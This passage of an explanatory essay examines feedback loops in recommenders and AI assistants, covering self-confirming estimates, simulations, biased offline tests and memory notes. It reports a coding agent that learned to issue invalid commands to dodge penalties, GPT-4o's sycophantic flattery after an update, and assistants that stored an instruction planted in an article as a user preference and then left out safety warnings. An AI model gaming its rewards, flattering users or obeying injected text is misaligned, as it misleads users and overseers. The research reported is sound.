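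Counting without regard to what was offered can also exaggerate a small real difference. In a model of predictive policing that Franchini reviews, police patrol two areas in proportion to the incidents recorded in each, and they can record incidents only where they patrol. If a patrol finds an incident on 60 percent of visits to one area and 50 percent of visits to the other, the first area's share of the records approaches 100 percent. The same would happen with an assistant that counts only the dinners Nora enjoyed, if one restaurant pleases her 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent. It would rank them correctly but conclude that she wants the better one almost every time.

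The correction for exposure described earlier fixes the counting error. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) studies systems that suggest new connections in a network. It proves that repeated training without the correction leads such a system to suggest rarely seen candidates less and less, even when they are relevant, and that the correction keeps the relevant ones appearing. In the urn example, Nora accepts every suggestion of either restaurant, so a system that counted acceptances per suggestion would rate the two equally.

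### Data that the system misreads

The assistant's estimate for the noodle bar stayed wrong because it had no data on the place. Even an assistant that shows every option and records every exposure can stay wrong permanently if its model of Nora leaves out how she uses its signal.

Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (2016) gives a general account of learning with a wrong model. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the learner takes the best action given its belief, and that belief fits the resulting data best among those it considers possible. None of the beliefs it considers has to be true. If a coin lands heads half the time but a learner considers only probabilities of 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, its belief settles on 0.6. A self-confirming equilibrium depends on missing data, but a learner in a Berk–Nash equilibrium can have plenty of data and misread them.

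Esponda and Pouzo's later survey, *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), gives the example of a worker who overestimates her own ability. Her output is (ability + effort) × the return on effort, plus noise. Her ability is 1 but she is sure it is 2, and the true return is 1. When her output is lower than she expected, she concludes that the return is low, so she works less. If she chooses her effort to maximize expected output minus half the effort squared, she settles at an effort of about 0.62 and the belief that the return is also about 0.62. She then expects an average output of 2.62 × 0.62, or about 1.62, and the true average is 1.62 × 1, also about 1.62. Because her results match her expectations on average, she never finds out that her best effort is 1.

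A naive assistant's model is also wrong, because it assumes that scores don't affect Nora, but its estimate can still be correct. If she averages the score with her own impression and k is below 1, the only estimate that fits the data it helps produce is θ.

The result changes if she adds the signal to her opinion instead of averaging the two. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example with a biased coin. With one choice of their numbers, an event would happen 70 percent of the time without a prediction, and each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50 adds 0.2 points to the chance. A prediction of 70 percent raises the frequency to 74, and retraining on that raises it to 74.8. Repeated retraining settles at 75 percent, where the prediction exactly matches the frequency it helped to create. A system that chose its predictions to minimize its measured error, taking its own influence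 into account, would instead predict 83 percent, because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict.

Suppose Nora treats a restaurant score of 5 as neutral and adds 0.8 points to her own opinion for every point above it. The trattoria is worth 6, but the only estimate that confirms itself is 10, since 6 + 0.8 × (10 − 5) = 10. If she instead averaged the score with her own opinion, giving the score a weight of 0.8, the estimate would return to 6.

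Labels can have a similar effect. In the earlier example, a "top pick" label worth one unit led a naive assistant to conclude that Nora preferred the trattoria to an equally good noodle bar, so the assistant will leave the label where it is. If the noodle bar had received the label first, the assistant would have concluded with equal confidence that she preferred the noodle bar. Even if the noodle bar were better by half a unit, the labeled trattoria would get 62 percent of her picks and keep its label. The assistant will move the label only if the noodle bar is better by more than one unit or a run of unusual picks tips the estimate. Unlike a score, which loses influence as it approaches the true value, a label has its full effect however small the estimated lead.

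Hidden causes can produce several self-confirming estimates at once. In *Dynamic Selection in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Li, Luo and Zhang (2021) consider an algorithm that recommends either a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 15 times some characteristic of the user, which varies from 0 to 1. An unobserved factor, such as free time, also affects the results and is related to that characteristic. The algorithm estimates this multiplier only from users to whom it recommended the risky option. Its estimate determines who those users are, and a different group produces a different estimate. In their example, multipliers of 2, 5 and 10 all confirm themselves, but the true value of 15 doesn't. Most of 500 simulated learners ended near 2 or 10. With an estimate of 2, the algorithm recommends the risky option only to users whose characteristic is above 0.5, although the right cutoff is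 about 0.07. Li, Luo and Zhang prove that such a problem can have any number of self-confirming values, arbitrarily far from the truth, and that occasionally choosing at random doesn't remove the bias.

A wrong model can also keep a learner from settling on anything. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who sells 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, but whose model can't fit both figures. After a long run at either price, the other looks more profitable, so the monopolist keeps making mistakes without holding any one wrong belief for good. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist mixes the two prices and charges the high one 1 time in 36.

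Which of these outcomes occurs depends on how the value that the assistant infers changes with the score it displays. An estimate stays where it is when the inferred value equals the displayed score. If Nora averages the score with her own impression and k is below 1, this happens only at the true value, so influence alone slows the correction but can't stop it. The error becomes permanent only if the option also disappears from the menu, the data repeat the estimate in full, or the assistant models a response incorrectly, such as an added bonus or the jump that comes with a label. The first condition is the hardest to avoid, because an assistant that lists ten restaurants out of 100 has to leave out 90.

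## What simulations and logged data show over many rounds

So far Nora has been the assistant's only user. A real recommender learns from thousands of people at once, so a mistake about one of them can change what the others see. Most research on this uses simulations, where the researcher sets each user's true values and can compare them with what the system learns. But the researcher must also choose how users respond to recommendations, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

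### Retraining in a simulated community

The simulation by Chaney and colleagues, which many later studies cite, has 100 users who each choose one item per round and never choose the same item twice. Ten new items appear every round. Users and items both have 20 hidden attributes, and the better these match, the more an item is worth to a user. (The paper puts the length of a run at 1,000 rounds, but the training schedules it describes add up to 100.)

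Each user knows about 98 percent of an item's value before choosing, and picks the item with the highest known value after the model's discount for rank. The discount is so steep that Nora, if she chose this way, would prefer a restaurant worth 6 in first place to one worth 10 in second, because second place cuts the 10 to 5.7.

The simulation compares six recommenders. The simplest ranks items by overall popularity. Content filtering matches an item's attributes to a user's past choices, social filtering uses the choices of people the user is connected to, and matrix factorization finds patterns across everyone's choices. The other two are benchmarks, one using a random order and the other an ideal order that ranks items by their true value to the user.

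To measure how alike users became, the researchers paired each user with the one the system considered most similar. They calculated each pair's Jaccard index, the number of items both people had chosen divided by the number that at least one of them had chosen. Two people with ten items each and five in common have an index of 5/15, or 0.33. Since people with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, the researchers subtracted the index the same users would have had with ideal recommendations. They also compared users' utility, the true value of the items they chose, with their utility under ideal recommendations.

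Systems that trained only once, after 50 rounds, made the paired users slightly more alike for a while, and then the effect faded. Systems that first trained after ten rounds and retrained every round after that made the paired users more alike than ideal recommendations would have, and this gap kept growing with no corresponding gain in utility. Only the random order had no such effect. When the researchers paired users at random instead, the popularity ranking had the largest effect and content filtering the smallest. The two training schedules also gave the systems different amounts of data to start from, so retraining may not explain the whole difference in results.

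Users who got less value from their choices generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbor. Homogenization may have harmed them, or the systems may have modeled people with unusual tastes badly, which would produce both the lower value and the greater overlap.

The simulated users infer nothing about an item's value from its rank, and because they already know 98 percent of that value, they could learn almost nothing from the rank anyway. The simulation is therefore evidence that prominence alone can make people's choices more alike than their tastes are, but it doesn't test the information effect.

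### Users who respond to the system's information

*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) simulates users who do treat a recommendation as information. Each item has a quality that everyone values and a genre, which is a point on a line. Its value to a user is its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's favourite genre. Users have only noisy impressions of both. They also see information from the system, such as how many people have chosen the item, and a linear regression combines everything into one estimate. The regression's weight on the system's information roughly corresponds to k.

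Recommendations based on past choices again drew people toward the same widely chosen items, so homogenization doesn't depend on assuming that users already know what they like. The range of genres each person consumed hardly changed, but it widened when the system recommended the most popular items within each genre instead of the most popular overall.

A displayed prediction can also enter the data by shifting the ratings users give, which is called preference pollution. In *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems’ Performance*, Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2024) simulated a system that trains on such ratings. Over time, its predictions became less accurate, and users consumed less relevant and less diverse items.

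The harm grew faster than the size of the shift. In the repeated-round model, the amount of data needed to correct an error also rises much faster than k.

The harm was greatest for less popular items and items with less distinctive content. For unpopular items, a likely reason is that the system has few ratings to learn from, so its predictions are less accurate. Ratings that move toward a less accurate prediction contain larger errors.

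The 2022 working paper by Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius, which has the same title, also tested deliberate manipulation. Briefly changing the predictions for a few items made the damage substantially worse and had long-lasting effects on what users consumed. This result isn't in the abstract of the 2024 version. If it holds for real systems, someone who inflated the trattoria's score for a week could benefit long after the score returned to normal.

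How much of this happens in practice depends on whether pollution persists, which is still an open question.

### The diversity paradox

Some studies have found that recommendations make each person's consumption more varied but everyone's combined consumption less varied, a pattern called the *diversity paradox*. For example, people in a neighborhood might each try more restaurants than before, but they would all go to the same few.

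Barlacchi and colleagues re-examined the paradox with a simulation that starts from real Amazon purchases by 1,021 people across 1,448 items, and from the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm, covering 9,254 artists. They ran eight recommenders for 24 simulated months and retrained each one monthly. They varied the *adoption rate*, the share of choices a user makes from the system's list of 20 items, from 0 to 1. Users are more likely to choose higher-scored items from that list. They make their remaining choices from a mixture of generally popular items, personal favourites and random unfamiliar ones.

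The study measures diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when choices are spread evenly and approaches 1 when nearly all go to one item. If Nora visits four restaurants once each, her coefficient is 0. If she visits one ten times and the other three twice each, it is 0.375.

At the end of the 24 months, the Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had clearly more even listening. On Amazon, individual diversity changed little, but purchases across all users became more concentrated. With the SpectralCF recommender, the collective coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. Raising SpectralCF's adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee purchases by 36 percent and cut electrical outlet purchases by 86 percent.

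Individual diversity, however, fell from month to month in both datasets at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore call the apparent gain "illusory", a product of comparing adoption rates only at the end.

That conclusion seems too strong. The decline occurred at every simulated adoption rate, including zero, where recommendations can't affect anyone, so at least part of it must have another cause. One possible cause is the rule for independent choices, which takes 40 percent of the options from the user's past favourites. The measure may also contribute, because it covers a user's whole history and repeat purchases accumulate over time. Comparing results across adoption rates in the same month better isolates the effect of recommendations. By that comparison, Last.fm users who followed them still had more even listening at the end.

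A user's listening can become more even without becoming broader. The individual coefficient ignores everything a user has never chosen, so if Nora ate only at the trattoria, her coefficient would be 0. Barlacchi and colleagues found a milder version of this with SpectralCF on Last.fm, where users spread their plays more evenly over artists they already listened to.

The study's results also differ from Chaney and colleagues' finding that retraining makes users more alike. On Amazon, three recommenders more than doubled the similarity between users as adoption went from none to full. On Last.fm, the largest increase was about 15 percent, and similarity fell slightly over time. Last.fm has many more artists than listeners, which leaves less room for overlap.

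The adoption rate is a crude model of influence. Users choose as if k were 1 when they follow the system and as if k were 0 when they don't. The rate is also the same for every item, whereas on MovieLens, recommendations changed people's expectations mainly when they were unsure about a film.

### How results change with the simulated users

Results in other simulations also depend on assumptions about users. In *Consumption and performance* (Zhang, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2020), recommendations helped better items rise to the top when users mixed several ways of choosing, but not when they chose purely by popularity. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2021), the bias toward popular items changed considerably over time and depended on users' preferences.

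Two runs of the same simulation can end differently, even with identical assumptions. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2022) trained a recommender on choices by simulated users whose preferences followed a known model. The recommender learned some of those preferences wrongly, and the same item became popular in some runs but not in others. This resembles the Pólya urn, where early chance picks strongly influence the final shares. A company sees only one run, so when an item succeeds, it can't tell from that success alone whether quality or chance was the reason.

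Concentration on popular items is the most robust of these results, since it appears with several different kinds of simulated user. The results for individual diversity and overall quality depend more on how the users choose.

### Recovering true ratings from one snapshot

Sinha and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They start from a real table of ratings and try to calculate what it would have looked like without a recommender. Observed ratings are the sum of true ratings and the recommender's contribution, and many combinations of the two give the same total. They need five assumptions to choose one:

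- The recommender predicts ratings from similarities between items, and its predictions enter the table when users follow and agree with them.
- An average probability can replace the unknown record of who followed which recommendation.
- Each user's average rating, and the overall size of each item's ratings, are about the same with and without the recommender.
- A single number, α, describes the strength of the feedback, and its powers give the strength of successive rounds.
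- The effects of successive rounds shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

The method then uses *singular value decomposition*, which splits the table into independent patterns, such as a tendency for the same people to like dramas. Each pattern has a strength. Under the five assumptions, feedback turns a true strength t into an observed strength s:

s = t / (1 − αt²).

Solving for t gives

t = (√(1 + 4αs²) − 1) / (2αs).

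With α = 1, the method reduces an observed strength of 0.5 to 0.41 and a strength of 5 to 0.90. It shrinks strong patterns most because a similarity-based recommender strengthens them most. It would shrink a pattern just as much even if the pattern came entirely from real taste.

Finally, the method plots each item's recovered ratings against its observed ones. Most points lie close to a straight line, and the method flags the ratings that don't as probably due to the recommender.

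The method identified recommended items well in artificial data with 1,000 users, 100 items and ten rounds of recommendations, though less well when the data were sparse. The artificial recommender relied on similarities between items, so it matched the first assumption. The researchers then applied the method to real data.

| Ratings | Feedback present | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jester jokes (two datasets) | None | 4–5% |
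| MusicLab songs, download counts hidden | None | 11% |
| MusicLab songs, download counts displayed | Counts of other users' downloads | 15% |
| Netflix | Recommender | 27% |
| MovieLens (three datasets of increasing size) | Recommender | 28%, 30%, 38% |

The order is about what one would expect. MusicLab, an experimental music site, provides the closest comparison, because each version had the same number of songs and about 7,200 users. The method flagged 11 percent of ratings even in the version without download counts, so the flagged share can't be the share that a recommender caused. The researchers set α to 1 for all the real data because this gives the sharpest contrast. Choosing α has the same drawback as choosing k in the restaurant formula, because it determines how much of the data the analyst attributes to the system.

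Some details of the Netflix results are plausible. Television shows, which tend to have their own following, had low scores for recommender influence. The first season scored higher than the second for 31 of the 40 shows with several seasons. Still, Sinha and colleagues call the table of true ratings a "convenient fiction", and nobody knows what any individual would have rated without recommendations.

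Zhou and colleagues are less optimistic. They found that past ratings alone are probably not enough to remove preference pollution, and proposed two methods that use additional information a platform can collect. The two groups disagree partly about what needs correcting. Sinha and colleagues mainly look for ratings that exist because of a recommendation. Their third assumption largely excludes the case where a displayed score raises everyone's rating of the trattoria from 6 to 6.7.

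### Tests that favour the system already in use

A company usually tests a new model offline before showing it to users. It hides part of the log, trains the model on the rest and checks how high the model ranks the hidden items that users liked. Such tests can favour the current system because its scores influenced the data, as in the trattoria example, or because it chose which items to show. If it mostly showed popular items, most of the hidden likes are for popular items, and another model that recommends popular items will do well.

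The problem also affects published research. Chaney and colleagues point out that many researchers test their methods on data from MovieLens, which makes recommendations using collaborative filtering, a family of methods that learn from patterns across users. New collaborative filtering methods will probably look better on those data than they should.

Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, showed that just a few items can change the result. They compared two standard models, BPR and WMF, on about 200,000 hidden MovieLens ratings. The table gives the models' scores on a 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality.

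| Ratings used in the test | BPR | WMF |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.373 | 0.369 |
| 3,445 less exposed films (99% of ratings) | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| Four most exposed films (1% of ratings) | 0.695 | 0.418 |

WMF did better than BPR on 99 percent of the ratings, but BPR scored higher overall because of four films. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Four films can change the overall result because the measure averages over users rather than ratings. These films account for 2,418 hidden ratings, which could affect the scores of up to 40 percent of the roughly 6,000 users.

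MovieLens has no ratings of randomly chosen films, so it can't be used to determine which model is really better. Two other datasets include ratings of random items. About 5,400 users of Yahoo's music service rated ten random songs each, and 290 people in a simulated online shop rated 16 random coats each. Jadidinejad and colleagues ranked 104 models by their performance on these random items, then checked how well several offline tests reproduced that ranking. Based on the rank correlations, the tests put roughly the following shares of model pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

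| Offline test | Yahoo songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test on hidden ratings | 81% | 60% |
| Propensity weighting | 82% | 61% |
| Separate scores for more and less exposed items, combined by number of ratings | 86% | 64% |
| Five most exposed items left out | 86% | 75% |

The paper proposes the third method. Simply leaving out five items did as well as it did for songs and better for coats, but worse for songs when the measure covered only the top five places in each ranking. Propensity weighting helped little, probably because the researchers had to estimate each item's exposure from its number of ratings.

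Testing a new model on live users avoids relying on data logged under the old model, but the new model still influences what users pick. *Understanding or Manipulation* (2022) points out that users may respond more to a recommender because it predicts their preferences accurately or because it exploits psychological weaknesses such as anchoring, so a higher click rate could have either cause.

### A field experiment on the loop

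The closest field study of the whole loop is *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), an experiment on a large short-video platform's campaign to reduce late-night viewing. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. It did this for a randomly chosen group of users and compared them with a control group.

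The campaign had the opposite effect. During the campaign week, late-night use rose 14.75 percent and total use rose 2.18 percent in the treated group. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and so rarely showed them any, which left it with too little data to correct the estimate. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed these users more related videos. This is the same problem as with the underrated noodle bar, except that here an outside event led to the correction.

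Because the platform assigned users at random, the campaign very likely caused the increase. Luo and colleagues' explanation, that the recommender detected an existing taste for celebrity videos, is less certain. They support it with logs of what appeared in users' feeds and with differences between users who had previously seen many such videos and users who had seen few. But some users may have acquired the taste during the campaign.

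The study doesn't measure what users concluded from being shown a video, so it can't separate the information effect from the effect of exposure. The MovieLens experiment by Aridor and colleagues measured users' beliefs, but not how the site's later predictions changed in response. No published field study appears to have measured both, so the evidence that the information effect builds up as a system retrains comes from formal models and simulations.

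## What changes when the system is a conversational assistant

The MovieLens and short-video experiments studied systems that choose items from a fixed catalogue. Nora's assistant runs on a language model, so it can also write options, argue for them and keep notes about her, and each of these abilities changes the loop.

### Options, reasons, recommendations and notes

A conversational assistant often writes the options it offers, such as draft letters or plans for a weekend in Lisbon, whereas a restaurant recommender chooses among places that already exist. The plan a user would have liked best may never be written, in which case it won't be in the logs. Propensity weighting doesn't help much, because although a language model can calculate how likely it was to write a particular draft, for a page of text that probability is so close to zero that the weights would be useless. Even when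 the options are real places, the assistant's descriptions can affect which one the user picks, for example by calling the same room "lively" or "noisy".

An assistant also gives reasons for its options. Nora can check some of them, such as a claim that the trattoria has a terrace, and these make her own impression of the place more accurate. Others, such as "it's your kind of restaurant", only restate the system estimate, so their influence belongs in the signal weight k. A transcript records that she agreed but not which reason persuaded her.

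The assistant may also recommend a single restaurant. Nora can then accept it or ask for something else, but asking takes effort. Suppose the trattoria is worth 6 points to her and the noodle bar 7, but the effort of another round of questions would take away 1.5 points. She accepts the trattoria, even if she has the noodle bar in mind. The assistant can infer from her acceptance that the trattoria was good enough, but not that it was her favourite.

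The largest change is probably memory. An assistant can save a sentence such as "prefers Italian food" and reread it when Nora asks about a team lunch, a holiday or a recipe. A mistake about one dinner can then affect the options it offers for unrelated requests.

### From one pick to the next menu

Suppose Nora asks where to eat on Friday and mentions that she is tired. The assistant offers two Italian restaurants and a noodle bar, and recommends one of the Italian restaurants because it is quiet and serves the fresh pasta she once asked about. She replies, "Fine, book it." The assistant then saves a note that she prefers quiet Italian restaurants.

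The note omits most of the context needed to interpret Nora's pick: the assistant chose all three options, two were Italian, it recommended one, and she was tired. Two weeks later, she asks for a place to take eight colleagues. The assistant rereads the note and again offers two Italian restaurants and one other.

If Nora likes all these places equally and picks at random, she will choose Italian for about six of her next nine meals, which makes seven out of ten with the first. About 67 percent of the options were Italian too, so her picks don't support the note, even though they seem to. An assistant that kept only the note, and not the options it had offered, couldn't compare the two percentages.

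### How assistants read past behaviour

*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) tests whether an assistant can fill in details that a user leaves out. For example, if someone who has booked cheap restaurants and compact cars asks for a flight without naming a class, the right answer is economy. The benchmark has 4,695 such cases, drawn from 459 histories that average about 15 conversations each.

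After every conversation, a language model in the PREFINE method proposes a hypothesis about the user, such as "prefers budget-friendly options". The system uses a second prompt to check the hypothesis against the whole record, and revises a rejected hypothesis up to five times. On requests that gave no other context, PREFINE scored 61 out of 100 on average across five models, compared with 35 for the same models when they reread the full history. When the missing detail had never come up, the scores were 32 and 18.

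For the final step, the researchers instruct the model that if a user has often chosen a value, it should "assume this is their preference". Neither this instruction nor the criteria for checking a hypothesis distinguish values the user asked for from values the assistant proposed. The benchmark couldn't reveal this mistake, because the researchers inferred each user's true preference from the same bookings. If an assistant had steered Nora to cheap restaurants, the benchmark would list cheap restaurants as her true preference and score a model as correct for inferring it.

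PREFINE's notes average 26 tokens, or roughly 20 words, which is also too short to preserve the circumstances of a choice. In a manual check, about one in six final notes contradicted the preference the researchers had assigned. Yoon and colleagues warn that a deployed system could use such inferences to steer people, and they recommend letting users inspect and correct the note.

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that watches a user's screen and learns when to offer help. The prompt that summarizes what Coco has learned includes the rule "Do not treat a recurring application, domain, or task as a preference." Someone who opens a spreadsheet every morning may do so only because their job requires it.

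That rule covers behaviour that work imposes, but not behaviour that Coco prompted. Coco counts a user's engagement with a suggestion as evidence that the suggestion was appropriate. One participant in the user study adopted Coco's idea of generating quiz questions while she learned new material, used it repeatedly, and found that Coco adjusted better to the habit over the following days. The researchers present this as a good outcome, and it may well be one, since the suggestion could have shown her something she valued but hadn't thought of, but Coco's records would look the same if she had merely gone along with it.

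Shao and colleagues address the problem of options that a system stops showing. If Coco learned only from reactions to its suggestions, it could respond to rejections by suggesting less and less, and so receive fewer signals. Coco therefore also searches its records for moments when it stayed silent and the user later got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help. The researchers acknowledge that these moments are possible opportunities, not confirmed preferences.

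Ten people used Coco for a week, and its score on a 0-to-1 measure of well-timed help rose from 0.20 to 0.52. The measure was based on participants' reactions, so some of the rise could reflect people adapting to Coco. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on simulated users and tested it with 34 real ones. Participants reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted to them, though a similar doubt applies to these results. More trust would normally mean a larger k, which makes each later pick weaker evidence of taste.

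### What a remembered taste for brevity removes

A stored preference can change what an answer contains as well as which restaurants it lists. In *Remembered as Brief* (November 2026), Cahyono measured this with 100 everyday questions about subjects such as health, money and safety. Each question came with a few saved facts about the user and two or three critical points that a good answer should include. In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, and the answer needs to warn about carbon monoxide.

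Cahyono gave five models the same questions and facts, and changed only what the assistant remembered about the user. Two other models graded the answers, and a point counted as missing only if both judged it absent. Twenty of the questions were about choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. For these, the graders also recorded whether the answer picked an option without explaining the trade-off.

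The table shows the effect of adding one remembered line, "Prefers short, simple answers".

| Model | Critical point missing, no such line | Critical point missing, with the line | Chose for the user, with the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3% |

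Without the line, the models chose for the user in at most 3 percent of answers. The last column is based on only 40 answers per model, so the differences between the lower figures mean little. With the line, 78 to 96 percent of the answers that left out a critical point gave no sign of the omission.

Shorter answers explain most of the increase in omissions. Across models and several kinds of remembered preference or trait, answers were 14 percentage points more likely to omit a critical point, but only 3 points more likely when Cahyono compared answers of equal length. Short answers can still include the critical point. In the generator scenario, Gemini kept a warning about distance from the house in a 23-word answer.

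The study also shows that a note about one occasion can easily become a general preference. In one control condition, the user asked only for a two-line summary of a news article, and GLM-5.3 Flash saved a note about brevity in 45 percent of cases. When the article contained a line telling AI assistants that the reader wanted short answers without warnings, Gemini and DeepSeek saved this as the user's preference every time. Gemini then chose for the user on 80 percent of the questions about priorities, and DeepSeek on 95 percent. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the request to omit warnings. The notes didn't record where a preference came from, so an assistant rereading one couldn't tell whether it came from the user or from a web page.

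One remedy is to apply the preference later. Cahyono had the models list the essential points before they saw the user's profile, then write a short answer that included those points. When the profile recorded anxiety and a preference for brevity, and the user also asked to keep things simple, this cut Gemini's rate of missing points from 68 to 44 percent. An instruction never to omit important information cut the rate only to 58 percent, although it made the model much more likely to say that it had left something out.

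Cahyono tested how memory notes affect an assistant's answers, but not how a user's choices affect later notes. No real person read the answers or chose anything. When GPT-6 Luna played the user, it made harmful or uninformed plans 20 to 23 percent of the time in every condition, perhaps because it already knew what the answers left out. Models also wrote and checked the scenarios, and the only human reviewer was Cahyono, who is not an expert in their subjects.

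A note that Nora prefers short answers could still be self-confirming. If she picks from a short answer and doesn't complain, the assistant may conclude that she wanted a short one, even though she couldn't know what a longer one would have offered.

### Training on accepted suggestions

Some coding tools complete the whole cycle within hours. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains the model on these decisions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward is

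0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next one takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions probably barely changed. Most of the gain in acceptance rate seems to have come from dropping suggestions that people would have rejected.

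The reward doesn't depend on why someone accepted. Suppose programmers would accept a suggestion 20 percent of the time on its merits, and their trust in the tool raises this to 30 percent. The suggestion's expected reward rises from −0.05 to 0.05, so the model learns to show it. The company's post includes no estimate of how often this happens.

Programmers' later actions are better evidence. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues apply the same approach to Cursor's coding agent, which makes larger changes. They release a new version as often as every five hours. In a test on live users, the agent's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. An edit that remains in the code is more like Nora's rating after a meal than her pick before it.

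The team also found that the agent could avoid bad rewards by affecting which of its actions produced usable data. Training originally discarded cases with invalid commands, so the agent learned to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers then counted invalid commands as failures and changed the reward for edits. Cursor's training had directly rewarded behaviour that kept unfavourable data out of the log, whereas a restaurant recommender loses data about the noodle bar as a side effect of ranking it low.

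In the best-known failure, OpenAI released an update on April 24 and 25, 2025, that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Since users sometimes favour agreeable answers, the company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

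OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. It relied instead on trials with a small group of users, which looked good. Those trials measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they had the same weakness as the training signal. A recommender has much the same problem when it checks its predictions against picks it has influenced.

This episode is strong evidence that people's ratings of an assistant can be a poor measure of how much its answers are worth to them. It is weaker evidence of a feedback loop, because it concerns a single update that lasted a few days. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It later added that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases,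 but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* (2026) as finding that sycophantic answers increased people's trust in the model and their preference for it. If so, a loop could form, because the answers that earn good ratings also give the model more influence over what people think next.

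### When people and models learn from each other

Experiments can trace a bias from people to a model and back. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder on average, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65 percent of new sets.

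New participants then judged sets of faces, saw the model's answer to each and could change their own. They switched on 33 percent of the trials where the model disagreed with them. Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the model's, also shifted. They answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time before working with the model, 56.3 percent on average while working with it, and 61 percent in the last block of trials. When other people took the model's place in the chain, the bias did not grow.

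The model exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time, because there was no other pattern to learn and "more sad" was always the most likely answer.

An assistant that recommends only one option could make the same error. If Nora chooses Italian on 53 evenings in 100, for reasons the assistant can't predict, the assistant will be right most often by recommending Italian every evening.

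Glickman and Sharot ran the feedback loop only once and didn't retrain the model on the last group's answers. Their task also had a correct answer, unlike a question of taste in restaurants. But they measured people's own judgement before and after they interacted with the system, which most recommender studies don't do.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model mathematically what might happen over many rounds. Each user in a group makes noisy observations of some fact. An AI system pools the users' beliefs and reports the result, which they add to what they know. Each side treats the other's belief as independent evidence, so when the system's report reflects a user's own opinion, she takes it as confirmation. Because confidence grows with every repetition, new observations matter less and less. In the earlier restaurant model, by contrast, k stayed fixed and errors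 faded whenever it was below 1.

The group fails to reach the truth if

number of users × AI's trust in users × users' trust in AI > 1,

where a trust of 1 means taking the other side's stated confidence at face value. With 100 users, trust just above 0.1 on both sides is enough. With one user, the two trust values must multiply to more than 1, so at least one side must give the other's belief more than its stated weight. In this model, then, a system that learns from everyone is at greater risk than a private note about Nora. Qiu and colleagues add that people may trust each source less as a group grows, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee failure.

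The researchers also used a small language model to simulate 100 users. The simulated users' opinions on political and social questions converged as they repeatedly consulted an authority that only summarized their own views. The researchers had told the simulated users how far to trust this authority, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how people behave.

The evidence from real users is a set of conversations with GPT models. The variety of ideas in people's messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts, but in some cases variety increased. A new version can also attract different users or encourage different uses, so the timing of the drops doesn't show that people were absorbing their own earlier opinions.

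### Which parts of the loop still rest on analogy

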